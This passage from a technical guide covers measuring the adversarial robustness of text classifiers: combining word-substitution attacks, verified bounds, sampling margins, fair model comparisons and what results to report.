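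For the same reason, the evaluator should add attacks that search in different ways and count only the examples that survive all of them. A single attack can be misleading. In *AdaptDel*'s tests on 200 IMDB reviews, a classifier trained with FreeLB, a form of adversarial training that alters word vectors, kept 73.5% accuracy under the attack CLARE, the best of four models, but only 6.0% under BERT-Attack, the worst of the four. The two attacks also allow different changes, so the search may not explain the whole difference.

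Tightening the bound tests whether the original bound was too loose. If the tighter bound proves another example robust, the original was too loose for that example. If it proves no more examples robust, the remaining ones may be fragile, or the new bound may still be too loose.

An exact check on a random subset of the unresolved examples estimates both how often the attack missed a counterexample and how often the proof failed on a robust example. If the 60 examples settled in the worked case were chosen at random from the 140 unresolved ones, the attack missed counterexamples in about a quarter of the 140, and the proof failed on the other three quarters, which were robust. Applying the same proportions to the remaining 80 gives a robust accuracy of about 53.5%, with a 95% margin of error of 1.2 points from sampling only 60.

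This estimate isn't valid if the evaluator checked those 60 because they had the smallest perturbation sets, since results on short texts can differ from results on long ones. In that case, only the range of 47.5% to 55.5% is justified. If the oracle runs out of time on some texts in a random subset, those texts should stay in the sample as unresolved.

### Comparing two models

A fair comparison of two models uses the same test examples, perturbation set and limits on computation for both. It also needs an attack that neither model was trained on. Hou and colleagues trained one BERT classifier on examples from TextFooler and another on examples from TextGrad, and tested both on short film reviews.

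| Trained against | Nominal | TextFooler | TextGrad | BERT-Attack | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 88.16% | 49.70% | 16.03% | 20.81% | 19.82% |
| TextGrad | 80.40% | 33.94% | 50.58% | 27.62% | 41.13% |

Each model scores higher than the other under the attack it trained against. Neither model trained against BERT-Attack or BAE, and the TextGrad-trained model scores 6.8 points higher under the first and 21.3 points higher under the second. However, an attack that is new to a model can still closely resemble one from its training. BERT-Attack and BAE, like TextGrad, take their substitutes from a language model that predicts words from context, while TextFooler uses word vectors.

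Hou and colleagues also average the scores over several attacks. The average is hard to interpret because including a weak attack raises it without making the model more robust. If the perturbation set includes everything these four attacks can produce, the lowest score in each row is an upper bound on robust accuracy. The bounds are 16.03% and 27.62%, and the share of examples that survive all four attacks could be even lower.

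When two models have the same perturbation sets, a counterexample for one is worth trying on the other. This test takes only one forward pass and can reveal failures that the search on the second model missed.

The evaluator shouldn't rank the models if their ranges of possible robust accuracy overlap. Ladner and colleagues describe two networks that classify small photographs. α,β-CROWN tried to verify both on the same 10,000 images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. It verified 66.04% for the narrower network and ran out of time on 6.58%, so robust accuracy is between 66.0% and 72.6%. For the wider network, it verified 60.28% and ran out of time on 14.33%, giving a range of 60.3% to 74.6%. The narrower network has the higher verified accuracy, but the wider one could be more robust.

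Even if the ranges don't overlap, the lead may not hold on new texts. That depends on sampling error, which using the same examples for both models usually reduces. Suppose exact checking settles all 1,000 examples for both, with 90 robust only for model A and 50 robust only for model B. A leads by 4.0 points, and the 95% margin on the difference is

1.96 · √(90 + 50 − (90 − 50)²/1,000) / 1,000,

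or about 2.3 points. With two separate samples of 1,000 and scores near 50%, the margin would be about 4.4 points, too large to establish the lead.

### What to report

The table lists the details a reader needs to interpret any of these scores, with the AG News results of Abad Rocamora and colleagues as an example.

| Detail | What the results include |
|---|---|
| Perturbation set | Insertions, deletions and replacements of characters, using every character in the dataset, in lower case |
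| Perturbation budget | One or two edits |
| Test examples | The first 1,000 |
| Attack and its cost | Charmer, with average seconds per text instead of queries |
| Random seeds | Three training runs, with standard deviations in an appendix |
| Unfinished checks | The two-edit oracle marked as out of time, with no partial score |
| Direction of error | Verified accuracy described as a lower bound, but no directions marked in the table of scores |
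| Sampling error | Not in the table of scores |

This table is good by the field's standards because it includes nominal accuracy, an attack, an exact check and two proofs. For the most accurate classifier under one edit, Charmer gives an upper bound of 62.20% on robust accuracy, LipsLev gives a lower bound of 38.80%, and the oracle gives the exact value of 62.07%.

The Charmer score's standard deviation of 0.75 points describes only the variation between training runs. The sampling margin is about 3.0 points, and averaging three runs on the same texts doesn't remove it. The first 1,000 texts are a random sample only if the order of the file is effectively random.

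The perturbation budget can greatly affect a score. In Hou and colleagues' tests, the TextGrad attack succeeded against an ordinary BERT model on 31.6% of inputs when it could change 5% of the words, and on 93.5% when it could change 25%. The query limit matters too, and *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* recommends reporting the search procedure with every failed attack.

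Seeds matter during testing as well as training if the model is random. *AdaptDel* measured its voting classifier's accuracy on IMDB before each of five attacks, and the results ranged from 86.0% to 89.0%. The FreeLB classifier, which doesn't vote over random copies, scored 94.0% every time.

An evaluator also has to say how unfinished attacks were counted. *AdaptDel* stops an attack after 3,000 queries or two hours per text and counts the text as robust in either case. This is the right choice for an upper bound, but a report should give the number of texts that reached each limit. If the attack ran out of time on a quarter of the texts, a reader should trust the score much less than if it never did.

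For verified accuracy, a report should include the verifier's name and whether its proofs are deterministic or statistical. SobolBox, another contest entrant, can return a result that a property holds when limits estimated from sampled outputs rule out a violation. Its developer describes those results as unsound, so they shouldn't count towards verified accuracy. If the proof covers regions around sentence embeddings, Casadio and colleagues recommend reporting how many altered sentences fall inside the verified regions and how often those regions contain sentences from another class.

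### Which score suits which decision

A developer choosing among dozens of training runs can usually run only a quick test on each. Measuring nominal accuracy and accuracy under an attack that none of the models trained against is enough to discard the weakest. The developer can then use the full procedure to compare the few that remain, preferably on new examples, because the best of many noisy scores tends to be too high. Verified accuracy is a suitable basis for the choice if the finished product needs certificates, since a robust model would be of little use without proofs of its robustness.

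When the goal is to find bugs, the counterexamples matter more than the score, and people should read them. The attack should continue after its first success on an input, because the model can fail on the same input in several ways. The attack can skip inputs already proved robust, which saves work.

Low adversarial accuracy on valid changes is enough to reject a model that must be robust. A claim of guaranteed behaviour needs a proof or a completed exhaustive check, and even then the score describes only the test examples. To guarantee something about a new text, the deployed system has to run the verifier on it, which LipsLev is fast enough to do, and pass the text to a person if the proof fails.

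Nobody has labelled the new text, so the certificate can't show that the prediction is right. But it covers changes someone made before the text arrived. Levenshtein distance is the same in both directions, so if an attacker made two edits and the resulting text has a certified radius of 2, the original is within that radius and the model would have given it the same label.
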